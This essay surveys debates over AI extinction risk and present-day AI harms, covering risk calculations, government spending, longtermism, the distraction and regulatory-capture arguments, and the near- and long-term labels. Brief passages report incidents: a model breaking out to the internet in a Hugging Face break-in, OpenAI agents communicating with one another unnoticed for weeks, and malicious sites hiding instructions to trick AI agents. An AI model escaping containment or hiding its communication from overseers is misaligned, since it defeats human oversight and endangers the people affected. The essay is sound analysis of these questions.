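A living person's risk of being killed by superintelligence is roughly the chance that it arrives during their lifetime multiplied by the chance that it would then kill everyone. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite a well-known, similar calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord. He gave human-level AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2120 and a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it did, for an overall risk of 10%. This figure differs from a living person's risk of death because most people now alive will die before 2120 and Ord's definition of catastrophe includes futures that people survive.

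The table below applies the same method to a 30-year-old who would otherwise live for another 50 years, until 2076. The inputs are illustrative and do not come from any forecast.

| Chance that superintelligence arrives by 2076 | Risk of death if the chance of extinction after arrival is 1% | If it is 5% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 4% | 16% |

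For comparison, about 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, a risk of roughly 0.6% per person over 50 years. Seven of the nine results are higher than that. But the results vary more with the chance of extinction after arrival than with the chance of arrival. Lowering the chance of arrival from 80% to 20% divides the risk by four, while lowering the chance of extinction from 20% to 1% divides it by twenty. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% will get a negligible risk however soon they expect superintelligence.

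Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for the overall risk directly, and the answers depend on the wording. Citing a 2022 survey, Tegmark wrote that half of researchers put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more. Shulman and Thornley report a median of 5% from the same survey, for extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that a later survey of more than 2,500 researchers also produced medians of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The surveys don't show that the researchers are right, but if even the lower figure is accurate and most of the risk falls within a young person's lifetime, AI is a much greater danger to that person than traffic.

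The two inputs may also be linked, because the sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time researchers will have had to make it safe. Suppose the 30-year-old's 50% chance of arrival is split into 20% in the next ten years and 30% in the following 40. If the chance of extinction is 20% for an early arrival and 5% for a later one, the risks are 4% and 1.5%, or 5.5% in total. Nearly three quarters of the danger then falls in the first decade, even though superintelligence is more likely to come later. On these assumptions, someone could believe that superintelligence is probably decades away and still treat it mainly as a near-term threat.

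### What governments would pay to protect the living

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on slightly reducing the risk of death from roads and pollution. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied it to catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They thought the usual longtermist argument would justify too much. If the loss of all future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens to make extinction even slightly less likely, and no democracy would keep such a policy for long.

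Shulman and Thornley used Ord's estimates of the risk of catastrophe over the next century, which were 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If these dangers are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so an American's risk of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. AI accounts for a little more than half of that 1%.

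Shulman and Thornley then considered a ten-year programme that would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On average, it would save at least 181,500 American lives. The US Department of Transportation's lowest value for a life is $7 million, based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or the extra wages they demand to accept a slightly higher one. At that value, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. They discounted this by 7% a year, assuming the benefit would come only at the end of the decade, and got $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the programme would be worth its cost even if it counted only the benefits to them.

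Most of that money would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for making AI safe. Their result is therefore a better argument for preparing for catastrophes of all kinds than for worrying about AI. But by the same arithmetic, spending $10 billion on AI safety is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. Whether it would do so is a matter of judgement, as is the estimate that the whole programme would cut the risk by 0.1 points.

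The date still matters in such a calculation, because governments discount later benefits. If the same reduction in risk came 30 years from now instead of ten, the $1.27 trillion would be worth only about $167 billion at a discount rate of 7% a year, and the programme would fail the test. At 3%, another rate that US agencies use, it would be worth about $523 billion, and the programme would pass. Even without relying on longtermism, a government can find that its decision depends on when it expects the danger.

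The economist Charles Jones studied AI alone. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. In Jones's model, people choose between consuming their income and spending some of it to make extinction less likely. The best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

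- how effective the spending is, measured as the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%
- the risk of extinction
- the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption

Jones considered 0.01, 1% and 180 plausible low values. Multiplying them gives 1.8%, which implies that a country should spend nearly 2% of its GDP on reducing the risk. In the full model, which gave no weight to future generations, the recommended share was 15.8% with the standard inputs and averaged more than 8% when Jones varied them at random. The exceptions to these high figures were mostly cases in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Sceptics dispute both the size of the risk and how much spending would reduce it.

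### Whether extinction would still come first

It is easier to show that a government should spend more on AI safety than to show that a donor should choose it over every other cause. Lifland objected that the US government's willingness to pay sets too low a standard for donors who want to do the most good, since they could save lives far more cheaply in poor countries.

Lifland made a rough comparison that counted only people now alive. He took Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI and assumed that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would cut it to 9.9%. With eight billion people in the world, that would save eight million lives on average for $3 billion, or $375 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life through global health programmes at $4,500. Although AI safety was much cheaper per life on these figures, Lifland treated the two as about equal because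 such estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100.

Others thought the comparison was too favorable to AI safety. One commenter expected later donations to achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion dollars did, because the best opportunities would already be funded. That would raise Lifland's cost per life to between $3,750 and $37,500, a range that includes GiveWell's $4,500. Another commenter pointed out that many of the eight billion people will die of other causes before a late-century extinction could kill them.

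Alexander replied to Lifland that ordinary people do not choose causes this way, and wouldn't consult a table of costs to decide between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. He also admitted that his concern for the future rested on a feeling that extinction would be extra bad, even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland wanted people to mention this when they made the case, because Alexander's original post had left it out and some listeners would be deciding what to do with their careers.

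Even so, Lifland agreed that "longtermism" was a misleading name. It suggests plans to influence events a century away, when an AI takeover might be only 10 or 20 years off. He disagreed with Alexander about how far the interests of people alive today can justify work on AI safety. A donor who counts only those people would need good evidence that that work succeeds before ranking it above work on malaria.

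### When the two arguments come apart

William MacAskill, a philosopher whose book *What We Owe the Future* made the case for longtermism, objected to *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* mainly because he thought people should promote what they fundamentally believe. Longtermists and people who care only about the living might agree about AI for now, but he called this agreement "very fragile". He accepted that a sane world would do far more to prevent global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. He also cited message tests in which longtermism did as well as existential risk.

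MacAskill gave two examples of campaigns that promoted a means and lost sight of the goal. People who hear that eating less meat is good for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which doesn't help a campaigner who wanted to protect animals. In the 1970s, environmentalists learned to oppose nuclear power, and many still do, though he considers it one of the best sources of clean energy.

MacAskill thought the warning about extinction could go wrong in similar ways. People might prevent extinction but let someone use AI to lock in bad values forever, which he believed would destroy much of the future's worth. Or AI progress might slow over the next ten years. People who had joined because they expected to die soon would drift away, and those who had recruited them would get a bad reputation. This is a real drawback of Tegmark's approach, since a warning tied to a date becomes less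 convincing if the date passes without a disaster. One commenter replied that longtermism does not avoid this problem, because people must believe AI is dangerous before they will work on it, whatever they think about future generations.

MacAskill's remaining worry was that people who care mainly about themselves and their contemporaries might want superintelligence sooner, because it could give them extraordinarily long and happy lives and the danger might seem small by comparison. Bostrom (2026), the philosopher who had done most to publicise the danger, worked out that argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will eventually die without superintelligence.

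Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's annual risk of death, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases people's average remaining years when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. When Bostrom included the possibility that waiting would make AI safer, the best delay was usually still less than ten years.

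The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that people would live another 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended their remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, the same formula would permit a risk of no more than 33%. Valuing distant years of life less than the next few also favours waiting longer. But 33% is still far above the risk that Tegmark considered intolerable. The "you and everyone you know" argument therefore still has a basic problem, which is that counting only people alive today can give them a reason to build superintelligence sooner as well as a reason to care about it.

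Bostrom does not endorse the conclusion. In the forum discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he explained that the paper examines what follows if only existing people count, and that he would not argue this is the right view overall. This did not reassure Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years. In *Full speed ahead!*, he feared that politicians would take the calculation literally. He pointed out that many living people care about future generations, and that very few would accept a large chance of dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thought that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. People can demand this without being longtermists, because their own lives are at stake.

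## The case for putting present harms first

The pause letter of March 2023 cited a paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Within days, the four rejected the letter. They replied on the website of DAIR (2023), Gebru's research institute, that the harms of AI are "real and present" and follow from what people and companies do with it. Their examples of those harmed included immigrants who face "digital border walls", workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering the outputs of AI systems, and artists whose work companies take for profit. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, because it steered the discussion to imaginary "powerful digital minds".

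In June, *Nature* took much the same position in an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) quotes the editors' complaint that the idea of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The editors also thought such talk encouraged countries to race one another and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risk.

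People who put present harms first argue that AI already harms identifiable people and that governments know how to help them. They also argue that warnings of extinction shift attention, money and authority to the companies that issue them.

### Harms and remedies

The first claim is the easiest to support. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* recounts a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported that the Israeli army had used an AI tool called Lavender to compile kill lists in Gaza. Other automated systems tracked the people on those lists to their family homes, where the army bombed them. The tools did what their operators wanted, so better control of AI would not have protected the victims. Philip Ball's *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) lists fraud, child sexual abuse images, copyright violation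 and political deepfakes among the dangers that need urgent legislation.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, described another present danger in November 2025. An AI agent that acts on someone's behalf may need their messages, passwords and bank details, and a malicious website can hide instructions that trick the agent into revealing them. Interviewed by Beatrice Nolan (2025) for *AI agents are an 'existential threat' to secure messaging*, Whittaker blamed "reckless deployments" on the need to keep up company valuations. Two years earlier, Malay Mail (2023) reported her saying that meaningful regulation would come from the people most at risk of harm, and that the industry had too much influence over regulation.

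It is harder to show that the remedies are known. Gebru and colleagues wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, identify synthetic media, and be accountable for what their systems produce. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, develops assessments of how AI systems affect people's fundamental rights. It also studied chatbots during regional elections in Germany and found that their safeguards against misinformation did not effectively protect regional candidates. These are practical steps, but disclosure would not stop an army from using a targeting tool. El Louadi, who wants governments to concentrate on observable harms, rated the tractability of job displacement as high, bias as moderate, and the concentration of power as low.

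### The trouble with "near-term"

These harms might last, although calling them "near-term" can suggest that they will soon be over. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, and that weakened democracies might then fail to cooperate against threats to everyone's survival. They consider this about as plausible a route to the collapse of civilisation as AI with the wrong goals. They suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model, but acknowledge that this suspicion needs research. If they are right, discrimination that begins today could be long-term in the same sense as the asteroid's impact, because its consequences would persist.

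The phrase can also make people who work on these harms sound short-sighted, as though only longtermists cared about the future. Loi and colleagues accept that future people matter and want today's decisions to leave behind institutions that can cope with whatever comes. They sometimes use "near-term" themselves, but they object to the implication it can carry that discrimination is a passing problem and less serious than extinction.

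They believe that longtermists cannot treat present harms and the risk of extinction as comparably important. Someone who multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a virtually infinite number of future people will get a figure that outweighs any violation of living people's rights. This is a good objection to the strictest form of longtermism. It has much less force against Shulman and Thornley, who valued American lives with the same method governments use for road safety, or against anyone who fears extinction mainly because it would kill their family.

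### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews, and gave it two premises. The first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- hype and investment in AI increase
- technology executives dominate discussion of AI policy and argue for self-regulation
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks
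- political leaders focus legislation on AI that might exist in the future

The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the evidence behind each conclusion is worth checking carefully.

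On the third effect, they concluded that companies do not consistently steer discussion towards the future. When Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images in 2024, for instance, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline, because immediate harms can damage a brand. They accepted that a company could distract people by talking only about future systems and playing down current harms, but thought this would be risky, since frightened voters might demand more regulation.

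The public can also be distracted from present harms without any company planning it. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argue that attention is finite and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. To show that such distraction occurred, a critic would need evidence that concern about surveillance or discrimination fell when extinction was in the news, or rose less than it would have otherwise. Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search data in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. These data make a large fall unlikely, but they don't show how much interest would have grown without the warnings, which experiments can test more directly.

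Politicians have limited time and attention. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass only so many laws each year, and that a law designed for superintelligence may make other problems worse. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might help prevent an uncontrollable system from spreading, but it could also reduce transparency and protect monopolies. There would be good evidence of distraction if legislators had delayed or weakened a bill on present harms because they were busy working on extinction risk.

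Swoboda and colleagues found evidence against this fourth effect in the United States. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Nicolas Kayser-Bril, 2026) offers a counterexample from Europe. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. This is the right kind of evidence, but the order of events does not show that the warning led to her push for a weaker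 law. The companies already had commercial reasons to want one, and might have got it even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Research funding is also important to AlgorithmWatch's case, though it is not one of the four effects. Loi and colleagues note that Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. That figure reflects the funder's priorities, but it does not show that work on present harms lost funding, since some of the donors might otherwise have paid for malaria nets. To show a loss, a critic would need to find funders who cut or refused grants for work on present harms so that they could pay for work on extinction. Loi and colleagues more plausibly claim that, within alignment research budgets, studies of extinction may crowd out studies of how chatbots manipulate users' emotions.

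Swoboda and colleagues rejected the second premise because attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and fear of extinction may lead people to consider other risks too. They conceded that some trade-offs exist. For example, a laboratory that wants less biased AI might clean its training data, while one that fears extinction might consider that useless. Their evidence refutes the claim that governments and the public have forgotten present harms, but it does not rule out smaller losses of attention or resources, which nobody has measured.

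### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Political opponents make this charge against AI companies but mean different things by it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Nation interprets this as a plan to obtain rules that would give existing companies permanent control of the market. AlgorithmWatch and El Louadi fear nearly the reverse, that companies will escape outside regulation by presenting themselves as the only ones competent to manage the danger.

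Evidence for Sacks's version would be strict requirements that the largest companies had asked for and smaller rivals could not afford to meet. Evidence for the other would be voluntary commitments in place of laws, or exemptions from privacy and competition rules. A company could pursue both strategies at different times, but a strict law that it opposes is evidence against both versions.

Loi and colleagues also describe influence through staff. In 2022 a fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that a foundation concerned about extinction had access to an important office, but not what Katz advised or whether any AI company benefited.

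Swoboda and colleagues agree that executives are prominent in policy discussions, but attribute this to the power and money executives already had. Many academics and politicians also signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. Swoboda and colleagues add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks of their products. Kayser-Bril draws the opposite conclusion from that history. Cigarette companies spent decades asking for more research, and he thinks AI executives have found a more effective tactic, which is to make current harms look small beside the end of civilisation. He doubts they planned this at a secret meeting and thinks they more likely saw how powerful the story was and kept telling it.

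In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball is more concerned about who gets to speak as an expert, and argues that the industry sets the terms of debate because journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best. That assumption is weakest for forecasts of AI's effects on society, since training models teaches someone little about politics or biology. But it would be a mistake to disregard what insiders know about how their systems behave in tests, because outsiders often cannot see that behavior.

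### Whether the warnings are marketing

Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026) argues that when insiders warn that their products could wipe out humanity, they imply that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The Italian weekly Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) explains that Seymour regards the warnings as "criti-hype", the political scientist Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that adds to a technology's reputation. Seymour also thinks the danger helps companies justify their race to build stronger models, because each can argue that less careful rivals would win if it slowed down.

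Critics have tried to link the warnings to investment. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, 17 days after its chief executive published an essay on the risks of AI. This is weak evidence, since investors had probably begun negotiating such a large deal before the essay appeared. Stronger evidence would be investors saying the warnings had persuaded them, or valuations rising more after warnings than after other news. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction had increased investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the growth and the fear.

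The newsletter Big Technology argued that the warnings of September 2026 were "a massive failure" as marketing. They had prompted politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and prepare to go public. Jacob Coxon had also left Anthropic before giving his warning, so he had less reason to promote its products, though Big Technology noted that whistleblowers can build good careers from speaking out. Ball thinks alarmism may work as salesmanship but still believes Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere.

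An earlier dispute at OpenAI also casts doubt on the idea that companies want their employees to spread alarm. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. If OpenAI did this, it apparently saw some warnings as a threat to its business.

Warning of a danger is much easier if you don't have to act on the warning. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an early reply to the *Statement on AI Risk*, asked whether the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, it argued, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once and handed everything over to governments. Kayser-Bril similarly notes that none of the executives who called for a pause in March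 2023 paused their own work. Executives could answer that the danger lay further ahead, but that is a reason not to describe it as immediate. They could also answer that stopping alone would only help their competitors, which is the argument Seymour objects to.

The fairest test of a company's warning is what the company asks for along with it. Andrew Griffin, in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?*, suspects that companies follow their warnings with requests for more money and lighter regulation. Where that happens, the warning serves the company's interests whether or not its executives believe it. Marketing does not easily explain why a company would support binding rules that would delay its products, and keep supporting them when legislators take them up.

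### A small chance of a very large loss

A company that profits from a warning may still be right. Within weeks of the *Nature* editorial, Price and Connelly (2023) objected in *Nature and the Machines* to the way it dismissed existential risk. Price later developed the reply around a principle he calls "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

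Price compares the editors with the managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could cause the rubber seals in its booster rockets to fail, but the managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management claimed the risk of catastrophic failure was one in 100,000, while engineers put it at about one in 100. Price suggests a much stricter standard for a danger to eight billion people, with commercial aviation as a rough guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is about one in ten million per flight. He regards this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI.

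The two sides therefore have different burdens of proof. Someone dismissing the danger needs to be almost certain, while someone urging others to take it seriously needs only to show that it is not negligible. Price thought *Nature* could not have had the expertise for such certainty, especially when leading AI scientists disagreed with it. He also warned that people who dislike a message often attack the messenger's motives, which matter only if they affect the messenger's credibility.

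Richards and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. They point out that an asteroid could also cause extinction, yet governments spend relatively little on preventing an impact because it is so unlikely. Price answers a similar objection by saying that the probabilities scientists claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The comparison with Pascal is also inexact if only living people count, since eight billion deaths would be a finite loss.

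But a danger can be too large to ignore without being the most important one. A one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average, fewer than many present dangers cause. At a probability of 1%, the average is 80 million. Price's principle therefore shows that the risk deserves investigation, but whether it deserves priority depends on how likely it is and whether anyone can reduce it. Richards and colleagues accept something close to this. They support some research on extinction and object only to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

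In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) disagree with Price more fundamentally. After reviewing the literature, they recommend paying less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how people build AI into society, because any future AI will develop from those arrangements.

### Whether fixing present problems also prevents extinction

Richards and colleagues argue that work on present harms would also make extinction less likely, because a superintelligence would have to overcome several obstacles before it could kill everyone. If they are right, governments have less need to choose between the two problems. A superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and raw materials until machines could run the whole economy. It would also need access to weapons, or the ability to manipulate people into acting for it. Governments can keep AI away from nuclear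 weapons now, and the training and software that protect people from human scammers could also protect them from a manipulative AI. Trying to predict a superintelligence's tactics, by contrast, gives regulators nothing concrete to do.

Some people who take extinction seriously agree with much of this. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how the two concerns can overlap. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball cites, attributed it to poor security at OpenAI, whose engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball thought that reports of a model "gone rogue" drew attention away from the people responsible. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face and would also help against a more capable system trying to escape.

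Swoboda and colleagues doubt that such measures would be enough. Protections designed for ordinary fraud might not stop a superintelligence from earning money, acquiring resources and persuading people. Researchers may also have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which present weaknesses matter most. How much the same measures help with both present and future risks also depends on the harm. Paying artists for their work would do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control, and a perfectly controlled AI could still help an army bomb people in their homes. Governments would need separate measures for problems like these even if researchers dropped the distinction between the two kinds of risk, as some want to.

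## The case that the arrival date should not decide the priority

Some researchers blame much of the conflict over near-term and long-term risks on the labels. Others argue that even a distant danger can require work now, because people may not get enough warning to make AI safe in time. If either group is right, knowing when superintelligence will arrive isn't enough to decide how much attention it deserves today.

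### What the labels combine

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers were using the two labels to describe four different things:

- capabilities: whether an issue comes from today's AI or from much more advanced AI
- impacts: whether it affects society now or much further into the future
- certainty: how well people understand it
- extremity: how large the harm could be

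All four are matters of degree, and definitions often switch between them. One definition that Prunkl and Whittlestone cite uses date for near-term issues, which society faces today, but capability for long-term issues, which arise mainly when AI is much more advanced. Job loss could count as both, since some workers face it now and far more might if AI improved.

The table below places three issues on the four dimensions. The placings are illustrative.

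| Issue | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software discriminates against some applicants | Current AI | Immediate | High | Serious, but far short of extinction |
| A government uses AI surveillance to entrench its rule | Current AI | Could last for generations | Moderate | Very high |
| A superintelligence escapes human control | Far more advanced AI | Soon or distant, depending on the forecast | Low | Could include extinction |

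Only the hiring software fits the usual idea of a near-term issue on every dimension. Even in that case, Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current systems could make society permanently less equal. Surveillance is possible with existing technology, but its worst effects might outlast everyone now alive. And if superintelligence arrives in five years, it will affect people sooner than many of the consequences of today's AI, even though it is called a "long-term" issue.

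The scheme still leaves one ambiguity in place, because "impacts" can refer either to when harm begins or to how long it lasts.

People who confuse the dimensions can end up arguing against claims nobody made. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, argued against Bostrom's warning by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not assume that superintelligence is imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk at that time, which a survey about dates could not settle.

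Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" are both inaccurate and loaded. They dislike "near-term" for much the same reasons as Loi and colleagues. They think "long-term" flatters people who use it for their own work and may be wrong, since AI that people cannot control could do significant harm within a decade, if it hasn't already. The Hugging Face break-in gives this last point some support. According to The Indian Express' *AI’s real danger is not the future*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had found a way to communicate with one another, and people didn't notice for weeks.

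Better labels would not end the dispute. Bristow and colleagues trace much of it to a disagreement about how likely AI is to get out of control. Someone who considers that risk negligible will think money spent on preventing it is wasted. The two groups also tend to have different values. One tries to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while the other gives priority to people who already bear most of society's burdens.

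### How present AI could contribute to extinction

AI might make extinction more likely without ever becoming superintelligent. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for something that would not itself be an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely, or makes people less able to respond. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push them to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

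Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI could act as a risk factor by increasing rivalry between countries. If the United States and China each fear the other will win a race to develop AI, both may neglect safety, build autonomous weapons and cooperate less on other dangers. AI also adds to the power of companies that governments already struggle to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

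These routes are plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer them as a hypothesis and do not estimate how much AI adds to the risk. Almost anything that worsens relations between great powers could count as a risk factor, including a trade dispute. A government would need some idea of how large AI's effect is before treating it as a more urgent cause of war than other risk factors.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

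If the same work reduces both kinds of risk, people can support it without settling which kind matters more. Baum (2016) made an early case for this, using research on side effects as an example. One engineer might want to stop a military drone from killing civilians while it hunts terrorists, and another might want to stop a superintelligence that trades stocks from attacking people. Both are trying to prevent a machine from doing harm in pursuit of some other goal, although a solution that works for the drone may not work for the superintelligence.

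Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed a more general approach from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without settling why. Countries with different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in this way. Such an agreement is most useful when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

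Stix and Maas feared that politicians would treat a divided field as a set of competing interest groups. They cite the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists kept to a few concrete goals they agreed on, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to influence policy.

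Both camps in the AI debate could support limits on technology that lets authorities covertly shape what citizens think and do. People who put present harms first would want to protect privacy and political freedom. Those who worry about the far future might fear that one generation will use such tools to impose its values on all later ones.

The open release of AI models is much harder to agree on because, as Richards and colleagues pointed out, restricting it could help contain an uncontrollable system but could also protect monopolies. Whether a government restricts open release will depend on which danger it takes more seriously.

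Stix and Maas acknowledge other limits to their approach. An agreement may collapse when AI changes, and reaching one too early could cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. People may also agree only on something vague, such as that developers should be responsible. A certification scheme that names particular safety tests is more useful but also more likely to expose their disagreements.

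Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, wanted people to distinguish evaluating a risk from the politics of risk. Evaluating a risk means asking how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The politics concerns the effects of talking about it, including who gains influence. Emily Bender, for example, called those who warn of extinction "not natural allies" of people who work on present harms. A better estimate of how likely extinction is would not answer that objection.

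Sætra and Danaher recommend evaluating risks with the methods that companies already use. A chemical manufacturer can clean up spills while it prepares for long-term threats to its business. It places each danger on a grid according to its likelihood and impact, then decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. In Sætra and Danaher's illustrative grid, runaway AI is unlikely but would have a very high impact, while discrimination is extremely likely but has a lower impact.

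Sætra and Danaher suggest that both camps might support audits of algorithms, but the camps would still have to compete for the auditors' time. If a regulator can carry out 20 audits a year, each hiring system it examines leaves one fewer audit for the most capable models. Sætra and Danaher think the two sides could at least argue openly about how scarce such resources are. They doubt that critics who see talk of extinction as cover for a sinister agenda would agree to fill in a grid.

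The grid also leaves out time. It can show that one danger is more likely or more harmful than another, but not that one needs 20 years of preparation and the other could be fixed next month.

### How long preparation takes

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that when to start worrying about a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will occur. If astronomers found a large asteroid that was going to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

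Russell's book *Human Compatible* makes the same point with a joke, which TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells. An advanced alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

Ng compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell objected that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments spend huge sums on making AI more capable. He thought AI development was more like planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe.

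If work on safety begins in year *S* and takes *L* years, it finishes in year *S* + *L*, and the chance that it finishes too late is the chance that superintelligence arrives before that year. As an invented example, suppose someone thinks superintelligence is probably distant and gives it a 5% chance of arriving by 2036, 15% by 2046, 30% by 2056, 50% by 2066, 65% by 2076 and 75% by 2086.

| Work begins | Chance of being late if it takes 10 years | If it takes 20 years | If it takes 30 years |
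|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 2036 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| 2046 | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| 2056 | 50% | 65% | 75% |

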